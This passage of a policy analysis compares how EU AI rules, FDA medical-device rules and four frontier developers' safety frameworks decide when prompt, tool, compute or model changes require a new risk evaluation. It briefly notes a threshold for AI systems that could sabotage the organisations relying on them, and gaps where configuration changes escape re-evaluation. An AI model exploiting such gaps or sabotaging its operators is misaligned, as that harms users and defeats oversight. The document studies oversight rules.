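Developers of models with systemic risk can follow a different approach, set out in the safety and security chapter, drafted by independent experts, of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the chapter must give the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, a Model Report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report must include the system prompt and the foreseeable conditions in which this explanation would no longer hold. The model therefore has an assessed baseline, though a chat system built on it may not.

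Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation "has been materially undermined". It gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or "affordances" (roughly, what its setting allows it to do) have changed or will change materially. Further training, additional tools and more inference compute are the examples given.
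- The model's use, or the way companies build it into systems, has changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- The earlier assessment now looks materially inaccurate, for instance because better test methods have appeared.

As well as editing the document, the developer must identify and analyse the risks again, decide whether they are acceptable and, if not, add safeguards and repeat the process. It can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The deadlines depend on what prompted the update.

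| Situation | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberate change undermines the explanation | Complete the assessment and update the report | Before making the change available on the market |
| Other grounds arise, such as an incident | Complete the assessment and update the report | Within a reasonable time of learning of them |
| The model is among the developer's most capable on the market | Give the AI Office an updated report | At least every six months |
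| The developer has confirmed an update | Give the AI Office access to it | Within five business days |

A developer may send the report or an update up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

The six-month rule has three exceptions. A developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every identified risk. To qualify for the third exception, the model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also be unaware of any difference in tools, safeguards or other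 characteristics that could materially increase the risk.

The first exception applies only if nothing has changed, whereas a developer must make an unscheduled update only after a material change. A small increase in the default token budget might therefore require no immediate update but still require the developer to file a report at six months.

Whether a change requires an unscheduled update depends largely on the word "materially", which has no numerical threshold. Given the AI Security Institute's results on hacking tasks, a developer that had assessed its model only at 2.5 million tokens per task would struggle to argue that an increase to 50 million was immaterial. If it had already tested the larger budget and found the risk acceptable, it could raise the budget without an unscheduled update because its explanation would still hold.

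The settings used in the original evaluation partly determine which later changes need a new evaluation. Under the European Commission's Code, developers must adapt inference compute, scaffolding, tools and prompts to bring out what the model can do. This testing must at least match the skill of the attackers they are worried about and the conditions of expected use, including tools and scaffolds. Evaluators must have enough compute for long runs and repeats, and the developer must leave a safety margin for later improvements and for abilities that its tests missed.

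If developers follow these rules well, ordinary customers' settings should mostly fall within the range already tested. The rules work less well for settings nobody foresaw. It is also hard to know how much computation an attacker will use, especially if performance is still rising at the highest level tested.

Developers must also run lighter evaluations between full assessments, at trigger points they choose and justify. The trigger points may depend on time, training compute, user access, inference compute or affordances. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, which evaluates AI models, shows how a developer might write such triggers. Its hypothetical developer runs light tests at each doubling of effective compute and before giving the model new tools. The draft also requires a full assessment for material changes to the model's "configurations", a word that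 Measure 7.6 doesn't use.

Measure 7.6 does not list weakened safeguards among its examples, but its general test would often cover them. If a developer's explanation relies on a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, removing the filter undermines that explanation. A new instruction to write shorter answers usually would not, though it would make the system prompt in the report out of date.

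### Who is bound and who enforces the rules

Providers must meet the duties in the Act, but signing the Code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show compliance in other ways. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Meta declined to sign. Meta must still assess and reduce the systemic risks of any of its models that fall in this group, but it has not committed to Measure 7.6 or its deadlines.

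These rules directly affect few companies. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the drafting group assumed that about 5 to 15 providers had systemic-risk duties. A hospital that writes its own system prompt has no obligations under the Code. If many hospitals started using a model in a new way, the developer might have to update its report, but only once it learned of the change.

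The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through the AI Office. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. These powers let it demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. It can also fine providers, for example if they fail to notify it that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk.

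These powers let the AI Office question a developer's claim that a change was immaterial. Signatories must keep records of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, track the main decisions in their risk assessment, and provide this information if the Office asks. A modifier's records of its training run would be the obvious evidence of whether it crossed the one-third threshold. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

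### The case for and against a compute line

A company can calculate its training compute before it starts, so it knows in advance whether it will become a provider. Two companies that do the same work should get about the same figure, and an authority can check it against hardware records. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities but considers it the most suitable measure for now. The high threshold also spares thousands of small businesses from testing every adaptation as if they had built a new model.

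These are good reasons for using the line to decide who counts as a model's provider, but weaker ones for using it to decide whether a change is dangerous. Hacker and Holweg imagine a company that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. The fine-tuning takes little computation and a chatbot isn't normally high-risk, so if modifiers had no duties, nobody would have to evaluate the result. The original developer didn't do the fine-tuning and may not know about it. A modifier below the one-third line is in much the same position as that company.

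The allowance also grows with the original model. A company may use up to 10²⁵ operations to modify the model in the example, which equals the Act's systemic-risk threshold for a model built from scratch. If the original model were ten times larger, the allowance would be ten times that threshold.

Some important modifications do cross the threshold. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the initial run may have accounted for 40% of the compute behind OpenAI's o1. That is two thirds as much compute as the initial run used, so an outside company that did the same to a finished model would cross the threshold. But no configuration change, however large, can cross it.

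### Adding an examination of consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a second test, a "consequence scan" in which the modifier examines how a change could affect everyone involved. They base the scan on an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. A company would normally become a provider if it crossed the compute threshold or if the scan found a major risk.

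They reject two simpler options. Treating every fine-tuning run as substantial until full tests prove otherwise would fit the Act's focus on risk, but many companies couldn't afford the tests. Relying on compute alone would be easy, but it would miss changes that use little compute and have large effects. The table shows how their combined test would treat several changes by a downstream company. The last row is a case they don't discuss.

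| Change | Crosses the compute line? | Likely result of the consequence scan |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from an ordinary company archive | No | No major new risk |
| Retrieval from a nuclear oversight agency's files | No | Possible major risk |
| System prompt that asks for hate speech | No | Major risk |
| Fine-tuning on a small, badly biased dataset | No | Major risk |
| Twenty times more tokens for a hacking agent | No | Depends on tests of hacking ability |

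The combined test does better than the compute line on the middle three rows. In the last row, the company has to run the agent at both budgets to know what has changed, because thinking carefully about consequences isn't enough. The test also doesn't define a "major" risk, so two honest companies could reach different answers about the same change. The Joint Research Centre's measures could settle how much the behaviour had changed, but not whether the risk was major.

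Hacker and Holweg's hardest case is a company's assistant for maintaining heavy machinery that retrieves outdated manuals, which could lead to workers being hurt or killed. A consequence scan would reveal the danger, but Hacker and Holweg would still not treat the company as a model provider. They argue that the fault lies in the choice of documents and that the tests required of model providers might miss it, because those tests would often compare the answers with the same outdated manuals. They would leave the case to liability law and, where applicable, the rules for high-risk systems. They would treat the company as a model provider only if retrieval created catastrophic risks.

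That reasoning is sensible, but it weakens their treatment of system prompts. A prompt that asks for hate speech is also part of the system and leaves the model unchanged, so it is hard to see why it is a problem with the model if outdated manuals are a problem with the system. They also write that a substantial modification generally requires changed weights, which makes the prompt an exception to their rule.

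The duties don't fit well either. A model provider has to document training data and copyright policy, which would do little about a dangerous prompt. Hacker and Holweg recognise that the choice between full duties and none is too crude, and propose two intermediate tracks. Companies that make substantial modifications would evaluate the risks beforehand, in proportion to the change. Companies that make minor modifications would analyse the consequences internally and keep a record, without having to test the model before release.

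The two tracks would suit configuration changes better than provider status does, since a company could test a risky prompt without taking on a model developer's paperwork, but they would need new rules. Hacker and Holweg were responding to a consultation draft, and the Commission kept the one-third criterion in its final guidelines. A company that writes a risky prompt for a system outside the high-risk categories still has no duty under the EU's model rules to assess that prompt.

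## Changing an AI medical device under FDA rules

In the United States, a company that changes the prompt in an AI medical device may need FDA clearance before it can sell the changed device. The FDA authorises the whole device, including the software around the model, and requires clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

These rules apply only to software that legally counts as a medical device. Federal law excludes some software that helps clinicians make decisions, if the clinicians can check the reasons for its recommendations. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), the FDA's 2022 guidance limited this exclusion to tools that offered a list of options. Under the revised guidance, the agency intends not to enforce the device rules against some tools that give a single recommendation. The exclusion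 covers only advice to health professionals, so a company that rewrote an unregulated assistant's prompt to make it advise patients directly might turn it into a device.

### Clearance, approval and later changes

Most devices that need the FDA's permission get it through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If no comparable device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer must provide its own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

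For a device on the 510(k) or De Novo route, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in its intended use. The rule is stricter for approved devices, where changes generally require a supplement to the original application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

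The word "could" makes this rule more demanding than the AI Act's test for a substantial modification, which depends on whether a change does affect compliance. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) tells manufacturers to judge a change's possible effects before testing it. If a manufacturer concludes that the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, including by improving them, it must submit a new 510(k) even if every later test succeeds. Test results can only count in favor of submitting, since an unexpected result means that the manufacturer has to reconsider a decision not to submit.

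### The decision steps for software

A manufacturer starts with its own intentions. If it is making the change in order to significantly improve safety or effectiveness, it probably needs a new 510(k). Otherwise it works through these steps:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the manufacturer documents it and usually needs no new 510(k).
2. Does it only return the software to its cleared specification? If so, documentation is again usually enough.
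3. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't already control effectively? If so, a new 510(k) is probably necessary.
4. Does it involve a new or altered safeguard that is necessary to prevent significant harm? If so, a new 510(k) is probably necessary.
5. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance specifications that are tied to the intended use? If so, a new 510(k) is probably necessary. If not, the manufacturer checks a few further factors, such as how much of the software it has rewritten, and documents its reasons.

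Significant harm means death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional treatment. Manufacturers often can't estimate how likely a software failure is. If they therefore can't estimate the probability of harm, the FDA tells them to judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone.

None of these steps depends on whether the weights have changed. Two of the agency's examples concern a surgical robot that stops when its two position sensors disagree by more than a set threshold. In the first, the manufacturer adjusts the threshold settings to let the tip of the instrument move further before the robot stops. This relaxes a limit on which the original clearance relied, so the manufacturer needs a new 510(k), although its own analysis found the wider limit safe. In the second, the manufacturer improves the calculation of movement and adjusts the threshold settings but keeps the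 same limit at the tip, so this step doesn't require a submission.

The amount of code changed is also a poor guide to whether a change requires a submission. Putting a new company logo on every screen may affect many software modules without requiring one, but replacing an infusion pump's single blockage alarm with two more specific ones does require one, because the alarm protects patients from serious harm.

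Changes below the application are harder to judge. The FDA mentions switching compilers, replacing software libraries and moving to new hardware. It tells manufacturers to consider how complex the change is and how it affects the device. A new inference engine seems to belong in this group. The compiler bug that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 is a good reason not to treat such changes as routine.

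The manufacturer compares each new version with the most recently cleared version, not with the previous release. If ten updates each lower a program's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, by half a percentage point, each drop may look insignificant, but by the tenth the manufacturer has to justify a loss of five points. It must document every change, including those that need no submission. Since February 2026, the rules for these records have relied mainly on ISO 13485, an international quality standard that the FDA considers substantially similar to its earlier requirements.

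### What goes into a change control plan

A manufacturer that expects to make significant changes can ask the FDA for permission in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA reviews each PCCP, whereas the AI Act leaves many providers to judge their own plans for later changes.

Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over predetermined change control plans in December 2022. Two years later, the agency announced its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the guidance differed little from the draft, except that it covered AI in general and not only machine learning.

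The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and The FDA Group reports that the update removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The summary in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the same three parts as before. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance covers the 510(k), De Novo and PMA routes. The August 2025 version still appears to be current in December 2026. Like the software guidance, it isn't binding.

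The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. In the December 2024 text, the FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For each change, the manufacturer gives the reason and expected frequency, and states whether software will apply it automatically and whether it will be the same on every device. A plan can allow a change at only one hospital if it describes the local conditions that justify the change.

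The manufacturer explains in the modification protocol how it will make, test and release each change. The protocol covers data, retraining, performance tests and update procedures, and sets the acceptance criteria in advance. The manufacturer tests the changed device against both the original and the latest version. If the device fails and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, it has to record the failure and abandon the change.

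The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others, because changes that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. For example, lowering the threshold and supporting a new brand of scanner might each add a tolerable number of false alarms, but together add more than a radiology department can check.

Most of the FDA's examples involve retraining, but a plan can also cover changes that do not alter the model's weights. In one example, the manufacturer of a program that analyses skin lesions extends it to smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The agency also says a plan could cover updated operating systems and cloud infrastructure, and suggests that manufacturers consider whether each planned change needs retraining.

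### Limits of a plan

Every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. In general, it must also keep the device within its indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients the device is for. The FDA allows some exceptions, such as use with an additional device. Planned changes should aim to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device that justified its clearance.

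If a change isn't in the plan, the manufacturer goes back to the ordinary decision steps and may find that the change needs no submission. In one of the agency's examples, the manufacturer of the skin-lesion program wants to offer it directly to patients. This requires a new submission because patients face risks that the plan didn't address.

A planned change can also require a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In another example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software for a patient group named in its plan but has to use a different standard from the protocol's for deciding which answers are correct. The manufacturer needs a new submission even though the plan included the change. Releasing the update without one could make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction.

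Changing the plan generally requires a submission as well, so a manufacturer can't relax an acceptance criterion after a disappointing test and proceed without one.

Under the law, a competitor that wants to show its device is equivalent to one with a change plan must compare its device with the version the FDA authorised before any planned changes. A later version can serve for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

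### A lower threshold on 1,000 scans

Suppose a cleared program gives each scan a score and flags high-scoring scans for a radiologist. The manufacturer lowers the threshold for a flag so that the program misses fewer cases. The weights and scores stay the same. The manufacturer tests both thresholds on the same 1,000 scans, 50 of which show the disease.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
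| Missed cases (of 50) | 5 | 2 |
| False alarms (of 950 healthy scans) | 152 | 228 |
| Sensitivity (diseased scans flagged) | 90% | 96% |
| Specificity (healthy scans not flagged) | 84% | 76% |
| Flagged scans that show the disease | 45 of 197 (23%) | 48 of 276 (17%) |

The program finds three more cases and raises 76 more false alarms, or about 25 for each additional case. That may be worthwhile if a false alarm takes two minutes of a radiologist's time, but not if it usually leads to a biopsy.

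The direction of both effects is certain, because any scan that scored above the old threshold also scores above the new one. The program therefore can't miss a case that it used to catch. The size of the effects is less certain. The test included only 50 diseased scans, so the true gain in sensitivity could be from about 1 to 17 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The loss of specificity is probably between 6 and 10 points.

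Without a plan, the manufacturer almost certainly needs a new 510(k). It is making the change to miss fewer cases, and that aim may be enough to require a new 510(k) at the first decision step. If not, the last step would require one. In an FDA example, a modified algorithm in an intensive-care alarm for dangerous heart rhythms requires a new 510(k) because it alters sensitivity and specificity. The manufacturer would have a better argument for not needing one if the original clearance had covered both thresholds as user-selectable settings, because switching between them would then arguably leave the device as cleared.

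If the manufacturer has a plan, the answer depends on how it wrote the criteria. The limits in this table are invented, though the third row is modeled on an FDA example about a patient monitor.

| What the plan allows | Can the manufacturer use the new threshold? |
|---|---|
| A lower threshold, if measured sensitivity is at least 95% and specificity at least 75% | Yes, the results are 96% and 76% |
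| A lower threshold, if the 95% confidence intervals lie above 90% for sensitivity and 75% for specificity | No, the intervals start at about 86% and 73% |
| Changes that reduce false alarms and lower sensitivity by no more than 2 points | No, false alarms rise |
| Retraining on new scans, with the threshold fixed | No, the change is outside the plan |

The second plan requires more evidence, which could be expensive to collect. If the program flagged 96 of 100 diseased scans, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would start just above 90%. But if its measured specificity stayed at 76%, the manufacturer would need about 7,000 healthy scans to show that its true specificity was above 75%.

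A criterion for sensitivity alone would be useless, because a program that flagged every scan would meet it. The FDA suggests that manufacturers explain how they will check that a gain in one measure doesn't cause an unacceptable loss in another. They must also convince the FDA that the trade-off maintains or improves the device's safety or effectiveness. For this program, they would have to argue on clinical grounds that detecting three more cases justifies 76 more false alarms.

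### What the FDA has said about generative AI

The FDA has published much less about devices that generate text. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a set of slides from the agency's digital health centre, lists unresolved questions about plans for generative AI devices in mental health. These include how specific a description of modifications can be, what limits a plan should place on automatic updates, and how manufacturers should monitor performance after release.

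In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices and invited comments on risk assessment, evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers and AI developers, supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

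A configuration change could affect where a device falls on the first of these measures. For example, a manufacturer that let an advisory device order tests would make it more independent without altering its weights. But the discussion paper sets no rules, and the FDA has not said how such a change would affect a device's clearance.

Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British regulators are still working on rules better suited to generative AI. The FDA also plans to finalise its draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. According to Guerrieri's summary of that draft, the agency advises manufacturers to monitor performance after release because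 changes in input data can make a device less reliable in ways that are hard to notice.

### Three changes to a language-model device

A hypothetical device reads a patient's record and tells an emergency doctor which diagnoses to rule out first. The manufacturer built it from a vendor's language model, a system prompt and a library of clinical guidelines. None of the examples in the FDA's software-change guidance or the December 2024 PCCP text involves these components, so the conclusions below are inferences from their general rules.

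The manufacturer first adds a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. If the line affects only the layout, the change resembles the FDA's example of a steriliser whose display gets larger type, a change the manufacturer only has to document. But a shorter answer might leave out a possible heart attack. The manufacturer would then probably need a new 510(k), unless the cleared device already had an effective safeguard, such as separate software that always lists urgent diagnoses.

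Some lines in a prompt may be safeguards. For example, an instruction to state when the record lacks essential information helps prevent a doctor from relying on a guess. Removing or weakening that instruction would probably require a new 510(k) at the fourth step. Restoring the cleared wording after a bad edit would usually need only documentation, because it returns the device to its specification.

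Next, the manufacturer replaces several guidelines in the library with new editions. This could alter the device's recommendations as much as a new prompt could, so the manufacturer has to consider the same risks. The FDA says a plan may cover new sources of the same type of input, but its examples are inputs such as images from another make of scanner. It isn't clear that a guideline library is an input in this sense.

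A manufacturer could still propose a plan for its library. The plan might name the publishers, allow only new editions of guidelines already in the library, and require the device to pass a fixed set of cases before each update. It could also specify when the manufacturer would return to the previous library. The plan probably couldn't allow adding guidelines for children to a device cleared only for adults, since that would change the patients the device is for.

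A manufacturer needs no submission to keep the library as it is, even if medical practice has changed. If each update took months to clear, the manufacturer might keep outdated guidelines in use, and patients could be worse off than with a lightly tested update. This is a strong argument for covering routine library updates in a plan.

Finally, the vendor replaces its language model. In the nearest FDA example, a patient monitor contains another company's blood-oxygen sensor. The supplier issues a new version with the same measurement specifications, and the monitor's manufacturer only has to make its software recognise the new version number. The manufacturer can document this change instead of submitting a new 510(k).

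A new language model is unlikely to qualify on the same grounds, because the model produces the recommendations. The FDA warns that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may require a new 510(k) even if the performance claims and risks stay the same. The manufacturer should therefore expect to need one, even if the new model tests well.

The manufacturer would have difficulty covering the replacement in a plan because it can't describe in detail a model that the vendor hasn't built. It could propose a set of tests that any replacement must pass. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept this as a sufficiently specific modification, which is close to the first of Guerrieri's unresolved questions.

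The manufacturer can't follow any of these steps in time if the vendor changes the model without warning. The FDA expects manufacturers to know which versions of outside software their devices contain, so this manufacturer probably needs a contract for a dated version of the model. The vendor would have to agree not to alter that version and to keep it available while the manufacturer seeks clearance for its successor.

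### How common and how public the plans are

There is little evidence on how many authorised devices have a PCCP. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) notes that the FDA accepted some plans before Congress gave it explicit authority. The FDA had also authorised several hundred AI devices by then, so many older devices probably have no plan unless their manufacturers have added one since. In its December 2024 text, the agency said manufacturers were still gaining experience with the plans and that it expected to discuss revisions with them during review. If they can't agree, the manufacturer can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised.

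Outsiders can tell whether a device has a plan, because the FDA's authorisation letter cites the plan by title and version number. They may learn much less about its contents. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates, but manufacturers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

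Because of these omissions, an outsider in the scan example who read only that the manufacturer "may adjust the threshold to improve sensitivity" would be unable to tell whether the plan allowed 228 false alarms or 400. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and current FDA submissions that found a persistent lack of the technical detail needed to judge how reliable a model is and how it has changed. Those findings concern submissions in general, so they don't show how much detail the plans contain.

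The device's labelling should mention the plan and describe the changes made so far. A hospital needs this information to check that an update hasn't disrupted its procedures or other software that uses the device's output.

### Significant changes to medical devices in the EU

The EU's guidance document MDCG 2020-3 also has a flowchart for deciding whether a change to a medical device is significant, but it applies only to devices certified under the EU's older directives. Manufacturers may keep selling these devices for a transition period. If they significantly change a device's design or intended purpose, they need a certificate under the newer Medical Device Regulation to continue selling it. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of representatives of national authorities, issued the document in 2020 and revised it in 2023.

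A manufacturer whose device already has a certificate under the newer regulation must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes, and the notified body decides whether they need further assessment.

MDCG 2020-3 has a main flowchart and separate charts for different types of change, including one for software. In the 2020 version, the software chart classed these changes as significant:

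- a new operating system or a major change to the existing one
- a new or modified architecture or database structure, or a changed algorithm
- a closed-loop algorithm in place of input from the user
- a new diagnostic or therapeutic feature, or a new way of exchanging data with other systems
- a new user interface or way of presenting data.

Fixing an error that posed no safety risk, updating security and making the software run more efficiently were not significant.

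The EU chart relies more on the type of change than the FDA's steps do. In one of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer of a laboratory analyser adds columns to a database table to stop the software from merging old and new records. This change needs no new 510(k) because it only restores the device to its cleared specification. Under the EU chart, the same change could count as a harmless bug fix or as a modified database structure. A list of types is quicker to use, but a manufacturer still needs judgement when a change fits two of them.

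The FDA and EU approaches would probably both treat the scan program's lower threshold as a significant change, the FDA because it affects sensitivity and specificity and the EU because it changes the algorithm. A system prompt is harder to place on the EU chart, which dates from before devices with prompts were common and has no category for them. A manufacturer could call a new prompt a changed algorithm if it alters the device's recommendations.

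The EU chart also has no equivalent of a PCCP. If the FDA had authorised a plan that permitted the new threshold, the manufacturer could use it in the United States without a new submission. In the EU, the same change to a device with an older certificate could require a new certificate first. This difference may narrow, since Al-Faruque reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised a document in August 2026 on how regulators can adopt such plans.

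## When frontier developers must evaluate a model again

The FDA's rules and the AI Act's high-risk rules start from a product's intended purpose, while frontier safety frameworks start from the worst misuse a model could enable, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. The developer of a general-purpose model can't narrow the assessment of misuse by stating an intended purpose, so it needs another way to decide when an old evaluation is no longer good enough.

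Four frameworks show how developers have tried to define when they must evaluate a model again: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, covering Google DeepMind's models), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The companies revise them often. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026.

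| Developer | What starts a new evaluation or report | Are new tools a stated trigger? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months passing, or the release of a much more capable model | No | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google | A new model, or a later version with gains that could undermine the case for its safety | No | An internal governance function |
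| Meta | A new model, much more training compute, or changes that materially raise dangerous capabilities | Yes | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, or new deployment conditions that earlier reports don't fit | Yes, if the new feature is significant | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |

### Anthropic's old triggers and their replacement

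Anthropic used to have the most mechanical rule of the four. From October 2024, its policy called for a full assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computation and the efficiency of training, so doubling both would reach the fourfold threshold. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, more attempts or a better scaffold.

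Only the second trigger concerned configuration. It required the company to evaluate the model again after six months of improvements to prompts and scaffolds, even if nobody could say how much they had improved.

The first version of the policy, from 2023, also relied on a safety buffer. Anthropic would test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and the tests were supposed to show that a model was still at least a factor of six in effective compute away from a dangerous ability. If a model starts exactly six times away and its effective compute grows fourfold before the next test, a factor of 1.5 remains.

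In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reports that its techniques were not "capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so in one domain it relied on observation and rough estimates. Some of its evaluations also lacked basic elicitation methods, including chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N, in which a tester runs a model several times and keeps the best answer. Any customer can use either method, so ordinary use could have gone beyond the tested configuration. Anthropic judged that there was little risk it had seriously underestimated its models. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because testers elicit less from a model when they are rushed.

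Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger and the six-month trigger when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version Anthropic (2026) listed on 2 December. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of any model it releases and considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.

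A company can't avoid the new rule by stopping at 3.9 times the earlier compute, and a Risk Report has to cover a released model whether or not anyone has trained it further. But Anthropic itself judges whether a model is significantly more capable, and nobody outside the company can calculate this.

The rule for single models also fits configuration changes badly. It applies when Anthropic "publicly deploys a model", and a new scaffold for a model that customers already use isn't obviously a new deployment. The rule also requires a comparison with the most capable model analysed so far. A smaller model could gain a great deal from a new scaffold and still rank below the company's best, so Anthropic would not have to publish anything until the next Risk Report. This is somewhat reasonable because the world already has access to the stronger model, but less so if the stronger model has safeguards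 that the smaller one lacks.

Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports describes its models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic changed a default setting the day after that date, and the next report came six months after the first, about seven months could pass before a report had to cover the change.

Of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns the automation of research. None is specifically about hacking, where the measured gains from inference compute are clearest. The best-documented effect of a configuration change therefore falls mostly outside the policy's stated triggers.

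### Google's "substantial modification"

Google uses the AI Act's phrase "substantial modification", but gives it a different meaning. It carries out a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before it first releases a new frontier model. A later version needs another full assessment if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

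To apply the first condition, Google compares the new version with the last fully assessed version on origin, size, types of input and general benchmark scores. To apply the second, it may run quick versions of its tests for dangerous abilities.

These comparisons take place "upon the completion of a post-training run", meaning the training that follows a model's initial run. This is a natural time to check a model, and engineers can't easily miss it. But a larger token budget or a new tool involves no post-training, so neither would prompt a comparison under this routine. Google also commits to managing risk before and after deployment, and it monitors released models for incidents. Monitoring could reveal that a new tool had made a model more dangerous, though perhaps only after someone had misused the model.

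Because a change must meet both conditions, weakening a safeguard may also fail to trigger a new evaluation. Suppose Google had accepted the risk of releasing a model with a dangerous ability because a filter blocked the requests that would bring it out. Weakening the filter would remove the reason for accepting that risk, which meets the second condition, but it would not give the model a new capability, so the first condition would not be met. Google would have to catch the problem through its separate assessments of how well mitigations work, for which the framework sets out no comparable test.

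### New tools and new conditions of use

Of the four policies, only Meta's describes the software around a model in detail. Meta promises a new preparedness report when it releases an existing model with changes that "materially increase capabilities" in the areas it tracks. Its examples include the "integration of new tools, scaffolding, or workflows", and it specifically mentions code-execution tools. The examples don't include a larger token budget, but the list is illustrative, and a budget that made a model much better at hacking would meet the general criterion.

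Meta also has rules for trial releases, which CERRE found hard to classify under the AI Act. Meta carries out a preliminary assessment before it gives a more capable version to a small percentage of users. If the risk is materially higher than earlier assessments indicated, Meta must add safeguards before it starts the trial.

Under a separate rule for changes in circumstances, Meta will promptly update a report if something materially alters its earlier assessment, such as a major incident or a move from a closed model to openly released weights. The move to open weights shows why deployment conditions deserve their own trigger. The weights don't change, but once people can download them, Meta can no longer enforce a filter or a token limit.

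The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, has a similar trigger. OpenAI must evaluate an existing model again if the conditions under which it operates change significantly and earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Such changes include allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights or adding a major feature.

That version may soon be replaced. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI regards its original framework, mostly written in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. Still, OpenAI was applying the Preparedness Framework in September 2026, when it rated its Astra model "Critical" for hacking, the highest level. It had earlier thought that Astra might reach this level, and decided that it did after gathering more evidence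 and running more tests. The rating describes what Astra can do in a favourable configuration, since OpenAI explains it as meaning that "with the right tools and access" the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems.

### A release that depended on routing

A model's configuration can also be the reason a developer feels able to release it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the public model came with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

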